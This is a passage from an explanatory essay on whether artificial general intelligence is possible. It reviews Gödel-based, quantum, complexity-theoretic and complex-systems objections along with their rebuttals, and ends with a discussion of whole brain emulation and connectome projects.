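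The physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in four steps. Suppose a system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, so F doesn't capture all my reasoning.

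The argument's weak point is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Gödel's theorem shows that if F is consistent then G is true, but F can prove this conditional too. To get further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F described a whole human mind, it would be too complicated for anyone to tell by looking whether it was consistent. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901.

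People also have blind spots of the kind Lucas attributed to machines. The philosopher C.H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true. Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, but this doesn't make him less intelligent than they are.

Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it. Raatikainen, who also rejects it, lists Gödel, Turing, Hilary Putnam, George Boolos and Solomon Feferman among its critics, and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". Even if the argument worked, it would apply to an ideal mathematician who never makes a mistake, but AGI only has to match real mathematicians, who guess, get things wrong and correct each other. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how well a program can do if it is also allowed to be wrong occasionally.

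### Is there non-computable physics in neurons?

Penrose concluded that if mathematicians do something non-computable, their brains must use a non-computable physical process, and that no established theory contains a suitable one. He suggested that this process occurs when a quantum system collapses from a mixture of possible states into a single state. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

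The proposal threatens the supposition only if delicate quantum states survive in warm, wet neurons long enough to affect their firing, and the collapse follows a law that no computer can simulate. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states in microtubules would last around 10^-13 seconds, about ten billion times shorter than the roughly one millisecond a neuron takes to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times.

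Some newer evidence suggests that microtubules matter for consciousness. In 2024 a team including the neuroscientist Michael Wiest reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest argued in 2025 that findings like this support a quantum theory of consciousness. But the drug could have delayed the anaesthetic's effect in ordinary chemical ways, and the experiment didn't detect any quantum state.

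Clear proof of quantum computation in the brain would still leave most of Penrose's case unsupported. Given enough time, an ordinary computer could calculate anything that a quantum-computing brain could. Emulation would take much more computing power, and engineers might need quantum hardware, but physics would still be computable. Only the non-computable collapse in Penrose's proposal contradicts the supposition that physics is computable, and the main reason to believe in that collapse was the argument from Gödel's theorem. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch said that he and most researchers in quantum computation found it implausible that quantum effects explain the brain's unique abilities.

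### Equations that no computer can solve

A more serious challenge to computable physics comes from a result that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981. The ordinary wave equation, which describes sound among other things, can turn a computable starting state into one that is not computable. Waves in three dimensions can converge on a point, which magnifies very fine detail in the starting wave. Pour-El and Richards designed a starting wave with so much fine detail that no program could calculate the result to arbitrary precision.

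Their theorem shows that a familiar-looking law doesn't guarantee a computable world. Copeland and Shagrir report that the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky doubted that the theorem refutes the physical thesis. He argued that the starting wave is so complicated that it would hardly arise naturally, and that physicists never measure anything beyond a few decimal places. He did accept, more generally, that physical processes need not preserve computability.

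Some spacetimes that general relativity seems to allow, such as those around certain rotating black holes, would let a computer run forever while an observer elsewhere waited only an hour to learn whether it ever stopped. This would solve the halting problem. However, the computer might need infinite memory, and the signal might destroy whoever received it, so it is far from clear that anyone could build such a machine. Nobody has suggested that human thinking depends on one.

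### Why noise makes analogue brains easier to simulate

A digital computer works with separate symbols, but many quantities in a brain, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, seem to vary smoothly, so it might seem that a digital machine must leave something out. In principle, a single continuous quantity could hold an infinite amount of information. For example, there is a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A voltage exactly equal to that number would encode the answers to the halting problem.

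To use the voltage, somebody would have to set it and read it with unlimited precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* says there is no evidence that anyone can do either. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random noise blurs it by one millionth of a volt. Then the neuron has about 100,000 distinguishable voltages, which a computer can represent with 17 binary digits. Noise obscures any further digits, so a skill that the person reliably has can't depend on them.

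The same difficulty affects a result by Hava Siegelmann, who proved in the 1990s that certain analogue neural networks can compute things no Turing machine can. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, notes that such machines seem physically impossible to build. Rennard also says that measurement cannot settle the wider argument, since a critic can always claim that a finer measurement would reveal a continuum. That may be so, but only detail that affects how well people think matters for AGI.

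If atoms decay at random, the sequence of decays over an infinite time is almost certainly not one that any program could generate, so the strictest versions of the physical thesis are false. But a program doesn't have to reproduce the particular random events in somebody's brain. It can use others, which engineers can supply by connecting the computer to a Geiger counter. The supposition that physics is computable therefore has to mean that a computer can work out the probabilities of random events.

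### Searle and the simulated storm

John Searle, whose definition of "strong AI" required a machine to have a mind, thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain. In a 1992 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote that this "follows trivially" from Church's thesis. (It follows from the physical version of the thesis, not from Church's own, which is about procedures.) But he argued that a simulation is not the thing simulated, so a computer model of a brain has no thoughts, just as a computer model of a storm makes nobody wet.

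Searle's best-known example is the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook and uses it to write sensible Chinese answers to Chinese questions. The person understands none of the conversation, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

Searle may be right about understanding, but AGI only has to do the work. Whether a simulation can replace the original depends on what we wanted from the original. A simulated storm can't give a farmer water, but a simulated translator can give a client a real translation, and a simulated pocket calculator can add up a real bill. Similarly, people outside the Chinese room get real answers to their questions, whether or not anyone inside understands them.

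Deutsch's reply to Searle misses this point. Searle had compared the idea that the mind is a computer program to earlier ideas that it works like a steam engine or a telegraph system. Deutsch answered that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics. But universality implies only that a computer can simulate a brain, which Searle had already granted.

### What if physics isn't computable?

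Without the assumption that the laws of physics are computable, AGI is only slightly less probable. Non-computable physics would be an obstacle only if human skill depended on it and no computable method could match that skill. Non-computable processes in black holes, for example, would not make accountancy harder to automate.

AGI might be possible even if the brain relies on a non-computable process. An artificial system doesn't have to be a digital computer, and if neurons can use such a process, physics permits at least one kind of device that uses it. Deutsch observes that if the behaviour of some physical system depended on a function no Turing machine can compute, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers might build a machine with artificial microtubules, or whatever the crucial part turned out to be. But they couldn't do everything in software,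 which rules out brain emulation on ordinary computers, so the main effect would be to lower the chance that people could find a way to build AGI.

Suppose someone puts the probability that artificial general intelligence is ever developed at 75% if physics is computable, and at half that if human skill depends on non-computable physics. If they think there is a 2% chance that it does, dropping the assumption of computable physics lowers their estimate to about 74%. Someone who finds Penrose convincing, and puts that chance at 80%, should lower their estimate to 45%.

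## Has anyone proved that AGI cannot be built?

No, but two groups of researchers have seriously tried, and neither relies on souls or non-computable physics. One group argues that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computing. The other argues that nobody could ever obtain a good enough mathematical model of a mind. Both arguments are about whether people could find a way to build AGI, so if either is right, thousands of years of effort might make no difference.

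### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating human-level AI is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to create it by machine learning, in which a computer works out a program from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a customer's complaint and a suitable reply.

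Ingenia has several advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors, a suitable program definitely exists, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. If we write situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s, with n digits for each situation, Ingenia's problem is as follows:

- **Given:** a size limit K, and a way to draw examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
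- **Task:** find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set a person might show in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would look human. δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, Ingenia can fail 999,999 times in a million, and a successful program only has to beat random behaviour by one in a million.

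Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. A method is tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and their "Ingenia theorem" is that no tractable method solves the problem. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption, roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them.

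A long future would hardly help if the theorem applied to AGI. If each extra digit needed to describe the situation doubled the work, a project that ran for 5,000 years instead of one could handle only about 12 more digits, and a computer a billion times faster would add about 30.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a supply of examples, each a string of n digits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

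1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of size at most k does noticeably better than tossing a coin. (Its success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.)

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which of the two cases holds is intractable, even though they are so different.

Now suppose somebody had a fast method, M, for solving AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show that M would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

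1. Give M the examples, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M must sometimes produce a program that beats chance. Even if it does so on only one run in a thousand, ten thousand runs will almost certainly include a success. If no program beats chance, no run can succeed. The whole procedure is fast, so it would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist.

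### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof wrongly assumes that M would work on the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance. These can follow almost any pattern, however unlike human behaviour, so M could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on them. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies this flaw. The proof first uses the symbol D for the distribution of human behaviour and later for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. It actually shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. A hash function, for example, might produce a pattern that no fast method can learn, since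 examples of its outputs don't help predict the next one.

Guerzhoy applies the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that something must be wrong with the proof. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so we can replace "human behaviour" with "the right label for an ImageNet photograph" and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these photographs. But computers have learned to do this, with a breakthrough in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

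A problem can be intractable in general even though many cases are easy. For example, no known fast method can always tell whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together, but one exists for lists where each condition involves at most two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues showed at most that learning is hard in general, but they needed to show that learning human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

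They also call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have messy data and no guarantee that a suitable program exists. Guerzhoy replies that they made the problem easier in those ways but harder in another, by requiring M to cope with arbitrary patterns, so the result is not a lower bound.

The theorem's low standard makes it even harder to believe that it applies to people. Suppose the behaviours are written replies of 200 characters. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply, so a chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would easily beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to meet even this standard and are only "decoys" that seem human because people don't test them rigorously enough.

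Strictly speaking, no chatbot could refute the theorem, because it describes how the difficulty of learning grows as situations get longer without limit. For the same reason, we can't use it to work out the length at which learning becomes impractical. The tasks people want done, such as a lawyer's review of a long contract, have limited length.

### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would then have to show that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy notes that human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

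The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Image networks, for example, learn easily from photographs partly because they look for the same features in every part of the picture. Guerzhoy accepts that people might never find a bias that suits general intelligence, but nobody has proved that finding one is impossible.

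One possible repair is to argue that because people can carry out any algorithm, their behaviour must include some patterns that are very hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads, since working memory is small. They can use pen and paper, but if the training examples include their written working, the patterns may be much easier to learn. The algorithms people actually use may also already exist as code that a learning system could read.

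Leaving out crucial information makes any learning problem trivially impossible. Guerzhoy's example is a one-time pad, a method of encryption that uses a secret random key. No machine can learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key, but no skilled human can either, so this wouldn't stop a machine from being AGI.

In a 2026 journal article about combining psychology with AI, Van Rooij and Guest again treated the theorem as showing that machine learning cannot feasibly produce AGI. They did not address Guerzhoy's objection in the article, which Radboud University publicised.

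Even a repaired theorem would leave other routes to AGI open. It would apply to learning from examples of human behaviour, but brain emulation would start from a brain scan, and a program can learn chess by playing against itself. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers couldn't get round the theorem by building one mental ability at a time, because joining the parts would be a tractable way of building the whole. But this objection depends on the same theorem.

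They mainly argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable and coming soon. They say that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That may be a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, but AGI could be 90% likely without anyone having such a procedure. Medical researchers have no method that provably finds new antibiotics, yet they have found many.

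### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the more sweeping claim that no machine will ever be AGI. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls their case "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

An earlier version of the argument, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), was that AGI would have to hold open-ended conversations, which vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Chatbots can now talk about almost any subject, which counts against this version, although Landgrebe and Smith still regard language models as only partial models of what people do.

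The book's argument is broader. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out premise by premise, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
3. To do that, we would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
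4. Nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. According to Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the book lists seven features of complex systems, including parts and boundaries that change over time, a supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and small differences that can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are also complex systems.

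Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can find out the equations and starting state of a complex system. Assuming that physics is computable doesn't answer this claim, because they don't say that the system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew both.

### A gamble that is good on average and bad for almost everyone

The most mathematical part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the quantity's average over one very long history equals its average over all possible histories:

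lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Rolling a fair die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

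(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many good rounds as bad ones, and a good round followed by a bad one multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%.

If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, average wealth rises to about $13,000, but the median player ends up with 52 cents. Only about one player in seven ends with more than they started with, and a few extremely lucky players account for most of the average.

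Landgrebe and Smith think this matters for machine learning because training relies on averages over past data. Training searches for a program that makes few errors on a set of examples. Statistical theory guarantees that the program will also make few errors on later examples only if they come from the same distribution. They argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't cover.

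### Does non-ergodic mean unpredictable?

The gamble is non-ergodic, but a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. If we track the logarithm of wealth instead of wealth, the average change per round settles to the same value in almost every history. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, but then the difficulty of modelling those systems must come from something other than non-ergodicity.

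In an even simpler case, somebody picks a coin at random, either one with two heads or one with two tails, and tosses it forever. Across all possible histories, half the tosses are heads, but in any single history the tosses are all heads or all tails. The process is therefore not ergodic, but anyone can predict every later toss after seeing the first.

The argument's better point is that a model trained on last year's data can fail badly this year if the world has changed. No theorem rules this out, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the model will fail. People have no guarantee that their experience will be a good guide to the future either, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. Guerzhoy cites Hume in his reply to van Rooij and colleagues, and argues that whether a machine can learn from experience depends on facts about our universe. Anyone who says that it can't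 would need evidence about those facts.

The definition of AGI also allows a system to keep learning after its initial training. People deal with a changing world partly by continuing to learn, and engineers could build machines that do the same.

Fortnow, in the theoretical computer science paper *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests that machine-learning models also manage complexity by using probability. A weather forecaster, for example, can give a 70% chance of rain without knowing where every cloud will go, and the forecast can still be good enough for a farmer to act on.

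### What neural networks can represent

Some people answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, with adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections. In one version, the theorem says that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε > 0, some network g with a single hidden layer satisfies

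|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, the universal approximation theorem seems to imply that some neural network could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, that it covers only a bounded range of inputs, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate.

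The objection about training is correct and important. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of units, so the network might have to be impractically large. Like the computability of physics, the theorem shows only that something suitable exists.

The other two objections are weaker. Eyes and ears receive signals within a limited range, and nobody lives forever, so a bounded range of inputs is enough to match a human career. A single function, with some randomness, can also produce the different answers a person may give to the same question on different days, as long as its input includes everything that has happened to the person so far.

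### Must an intelligent machine predict the world?

According to Rapaport, the book says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI doing complex tasks in natural environments. For self-driving cars, it asks for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't come close to this, since they misjudge distances and fail to see cyclists. A machine that made no more serious mistakes than they do would be at least as good at driving.

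Simon makes the same point about hurricanes. People don't cope with hurricanes especially well, and their best tools for doing so are imperfect computer models. If those models are good enough for coping, a machine can cope by using them too. If they aren't, people can't cope either, so a machine can match them without coping.

Approximations can also be very accurate. No general formula gives the exact paths of three bodies pulling on each other by gravity, but in 2022 NASA steered its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid millions of kilometres away. Simon mentions DART as a reason to doubt that complex systems will always lack good enough approximations. Brains are much harder to model than orbits, though, and DART doesn't show that anyone will model them well enough.

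If the argument worked, it would be hard to explain how people are intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Brains may do this with rough models of the world, in which case rough models are good enough, or without models, in which case a machine might not need them either. Either way, the brain is a physical system that copes with an unpredictable world, so unpredictability alone can't make coping impossible for a physical system.

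### Can people build only what they can model?

Landgrebe and Smith might reply that nobody can model the process in the brain that lets people cope. They object to Deutsch's principle on the grounds that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's 10^26 particles, but this objection applies only to an exact copy.

They also say that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it couldn't predict an open environment. But a real brain follows only one path too. An exact simulation of a good surgeon's brain, given a suitable body, would respond to an unexpected bleed as well as the surgeon would, without needing to forecast it.

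Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type, and AGI requires at most the second. Forecasters can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though they can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land.

The weakest premise is that emulating the brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith defend it by saying that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. But a pocket calculator gets the same totals as an accountant without modelling the accountant's brain. Rapaport similarly argues that most AI researchers want to reproduce what brains can do, not how they do it.

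Rapaport also notes that the book often says that no *known* or *existing* kind of mathematics can model a complex system. This leaves open whether people will invent another kind, and they may have thousands of years to do so. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that describes them as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

Even if only a complex system like the brain could be intelligent, Simon sees no clear reason why machines couldn't be complex too. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules, produces very complicated patterns that interact. Neural networks also change in complex ways during training, which is non-ergodic because one run can get stuck with a mediocre solution while others find better ones. If software turned out to be unsuitable, engineers could try growing networks of living neurons.

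Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a related argument in 2022. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody can list all its possible uses in advance. They concluded that algorithms can't discover new uses the way living things can. But a program doesn't need a complete list of answers to find new ones. A few lines of code can generate prime numbers indefinitely without containing a list of them. And if physics is computable, a good enough simulation of an inventive person would also think of new uses for a screwdriver.

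### Sorting the claims of impossibility

Sceptics often say that machines "can't" do something without saying what kind of impossibility they mean. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments about language models into five types, which are also useful for sorting arguments about AGI.

| Type of claim | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncomputable | No program could do the task, however long it ran | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
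| Intractable | A program could do the task, but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Unlearnable | A fast enough program exists, but the system can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Beyond the system's capacity | This kind of system can't represent the right program | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
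| Category error | The task isn't a matter of computation at all | The claim that text alone can't teach meaning |

If physics is computable, so is everything people do. Arguments about capacity usually apply to one design, and engineers can try another. Arguments that machines can't really grasp meaning don't matter for AGI unless they imply that machines would do worse work.

Fodor argued that intelligence involves working out which beliefs to revise when something changes (the frame problem), and that this is intractable in general. For example, if I move a cup, I should change my mind about where the coffee is but not about the capital of France. But people get by without solving this problem perfectly, and a machine might be able to use shortcuts similar to theirs.

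Guerzhoy gives a more general reason to doubt that producing intelligence is intractable. Physical processes on Earth have already produced people who use language. If no physical process could tractably do this, either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here or the standard assumption about hard problems is false. This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically" intractable, but not against the narrower claim that learning it from examples of human behaviour is intractable, because evolution had no such examples.

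Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are claims about what machines can learn. Such claims are hard to prove, and people have been wrong about them before. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggested that completing the phrase "Three plus five equals" was beyond any system trained only on text. GPT-3, a language model released that year, could do simple sums.

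Landgrebe and Smith's argument is closest to a claim of unlearnability, but it is broader because they also deny that people could design the right model. If sound, it would rule out every route to AGI, while a repaired Ingenia theorem would rule out only one. Their argument therefore deserves more weight in a forecast than the theorem, even though it is less precise. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of being sound can't put the probability that AGI is findable above 95%.

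## Must we understand the brain before we can build AGI?

The best case for a low estimate is that people would need a theory of how the brain produces intelligence before they could build AGI, and that such a theory may be beyond them, even though AGI hasn't been proven impossible. Given a laptop, the best clockmakers of 1700 could have taken it apart and measured every piece, but they couldn't have made another. Neuroscientists may be in the same position with the brain. In his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch wrote that "no brain on Earth is yet close to knowing what brains do" to achieve their feats.

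But the clockmakers lacked only about 280 years of physics and engineering, and their successors did build laptops. The eventual probability of AGI is low only if people can never develop the theory and can't build AGI without it.

### Is the brain too complicated for us?

According to an old saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Pugh, who credited it to his father, Emerson, and dated it to about 1938.

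The saying assumes that one brain has to do all the understanding. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, but thousands of people can build one if each understands a part and writes down what they know. Neuroscientists also work this way. In September 2026 an international team published a connectome (a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them) of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with help from AI, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Anyone on the team can look up any neuron in the map, which is too large for one person to memorise.

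People can also understand something without tracking every part. A chemist can explain why salt dissolves without following each atom, because the atoms behave in only a few ways. Parts of the brain are repetitive too. The wiring of a fly's eye repeats like tiles (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A ring of neurons works as the fly's compass, and activity moves round it as the fly turns.

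The more serious worry behind the saying is that somebody has to think of the key ideas, and we may be unable to, just as a million monkeys with a library would never think of the electron. The philosopher Colin McGinn made a similar comparison in 1989, when he argued that human minds are "cognitively closed" to the explanation of consciousness, meaning that we can't form the concepts it requires. We observe our experiences through introspection and brain processes by examining brains, but neither method shows us both. McGinn thought that something natural connects the two, but that we can't grasp it.

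McGinn may be right about consciousness, but we don't have to explain it to build a machine that performs well. His reasoning is also harder to apply to intelligence, because we can observe skill from outside and trace how signals from the senses lead to movements. Neuroscientists have already explained parts of vision, memory and movement, which would be surprising if we couldn't understand the brain at all. Even if there is a limit to what we can understand, it would apply only to minds like ours, and people may one day improve their minds.

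### Skills that nobody can write down

Early AI researchers often tried to write down the rules that intelligent people follow. From 1965 onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this would never produce human-level intelligence. He and his brother Stuart used the example of driving. A learner changes gear at the speeds the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without consulting any rule. If a programmer asks the experienced driver for rules, the driver can offer only the beginner's rules, and a program that follows them will drive like a beginner.

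Decades of hand-written rules did not produce general intelligence, so Dreyfus was largely right about that method. But machines can still acquire skills that people can't put into words, because neither a system that learns from examples nor a copy of a brain needs anyone to state the rules. Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid part of his objection, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

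Deutsch is sure AGI is possible but thinks building it will require a theory of creativity. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Programmers usually begin by specifying what a program should do. In *Creative blocks*, the full version of his essay, Deutsch says the ability that sets human brains apart "cannot be specified" in the usual way. Nobody could list the theories a creative physicist ought to invent without inventing them first.

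Deutsch has also argued that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, because human thinking is mostly about choosing what matters to us (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). AGI as defined here doesn't have to choose its own motivations, but it does have to match good scientists, so his point about explanations is more important. However, people can often test something they couldn't have specified in advance, as physicists do when somebody proposes a new theory. Engineers might therefore find a creative machine by trial and error before they have a theory of creativity, much as evolution produced creative people without one.

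Deutsch thinks a single idea may be all that is missing. He argues that humans have this kind of creativity and other apes don't, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ by roughly 35 million single letters, which is less than ten megabytes of data. But those letters modify a chimpanzee's brain, which nobody knows how to build either. A short answer can also be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess.

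His claim that the field had made no progress by 2012 is also doubtful. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet* called probabilistic graphical models, which let programs reason about uncertain facts, a very important advance. Whether they count as progress towards AGI depends on whether creativity is a separate ability or builds on more ordinary learning and reasoning.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a computer chip?

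Neuroscientists might hope that a theory will emerge once they have enough data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this hope on the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording treated a simulation of the chip as an animal whose three behaviours were starting up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of any brain. They then applied standard neuroscience methods.

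| Method | Finding | The truth about the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | It has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for just one game | They do simple operations, such as parts of addition, that aren't specific to any game |
| Compare single transistors with the picture | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
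| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check which regions' activity predicts activity elsewhere | Some real influences between regions | The method also missed obvious ones |
| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The signals are real but don't explain how the chip processes information |

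None of this came close to what an engineering student learns about the chip. The results suggest that better data alone won't produce a theory of the brain, which is much larger and has hundreds of types of neuron.

Jonas and Kording's results don't show that such a theory is unobtainable. They used classic methods and a narrow set of behaviours, and note that simpler programs written for the experiment might have revealed more. They recommend using chips to develop better methods, since researchers can check the answers. Neuroscience has thousands of years to improve on the methods it had in 2017, so we shouldn't judge what it can achieve by those methods.

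The experiment was possible only because a team called Visual6502 had already copied the chip. They removed the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all the transistors connected. Their simulation could run the original games. They didn't need to know how *Donkey Kong* works to build it, though they did need to know what a transistor does.

### How to copy a brain

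Whole brain emulation would apply the same idea to brains. It has three main steps:

1. Scan the brain. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope.
2. Interpret the images. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the points where it passes signals to other neurons, and people correct the mistakes. Researchers then estimate how each neuron and synapse behaves, partly from recordings of living brains.
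3. Simulate the result. A computer calculates how activity spreads through the network, which researchers connect to a real or simulated body.

Many fly models use a very simple equation for each neuron. Roughly, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i changes according to

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to it, and sⱼ(t) stands for the recent spikes of neuron j. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit it, and w is a constant that converts synapses into voltage. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

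The scan supplies the synapse counts, and researchers can usually predict from the images whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. As Mineault notes, a connectome doesn't record the exact strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of each neuron. Those have to come from other experiments or from guesswork.

### Forty years with a map of a worm

The worm *C. elegans* shows how much these omissions matter. It has only about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. But nobody has yet simulated the animal faithfully.

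OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes 136 neurons and 96 muscles, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as real worms do. Real worms also learn, sleep and search for mates, but neither model reproduces this range of behaviour.

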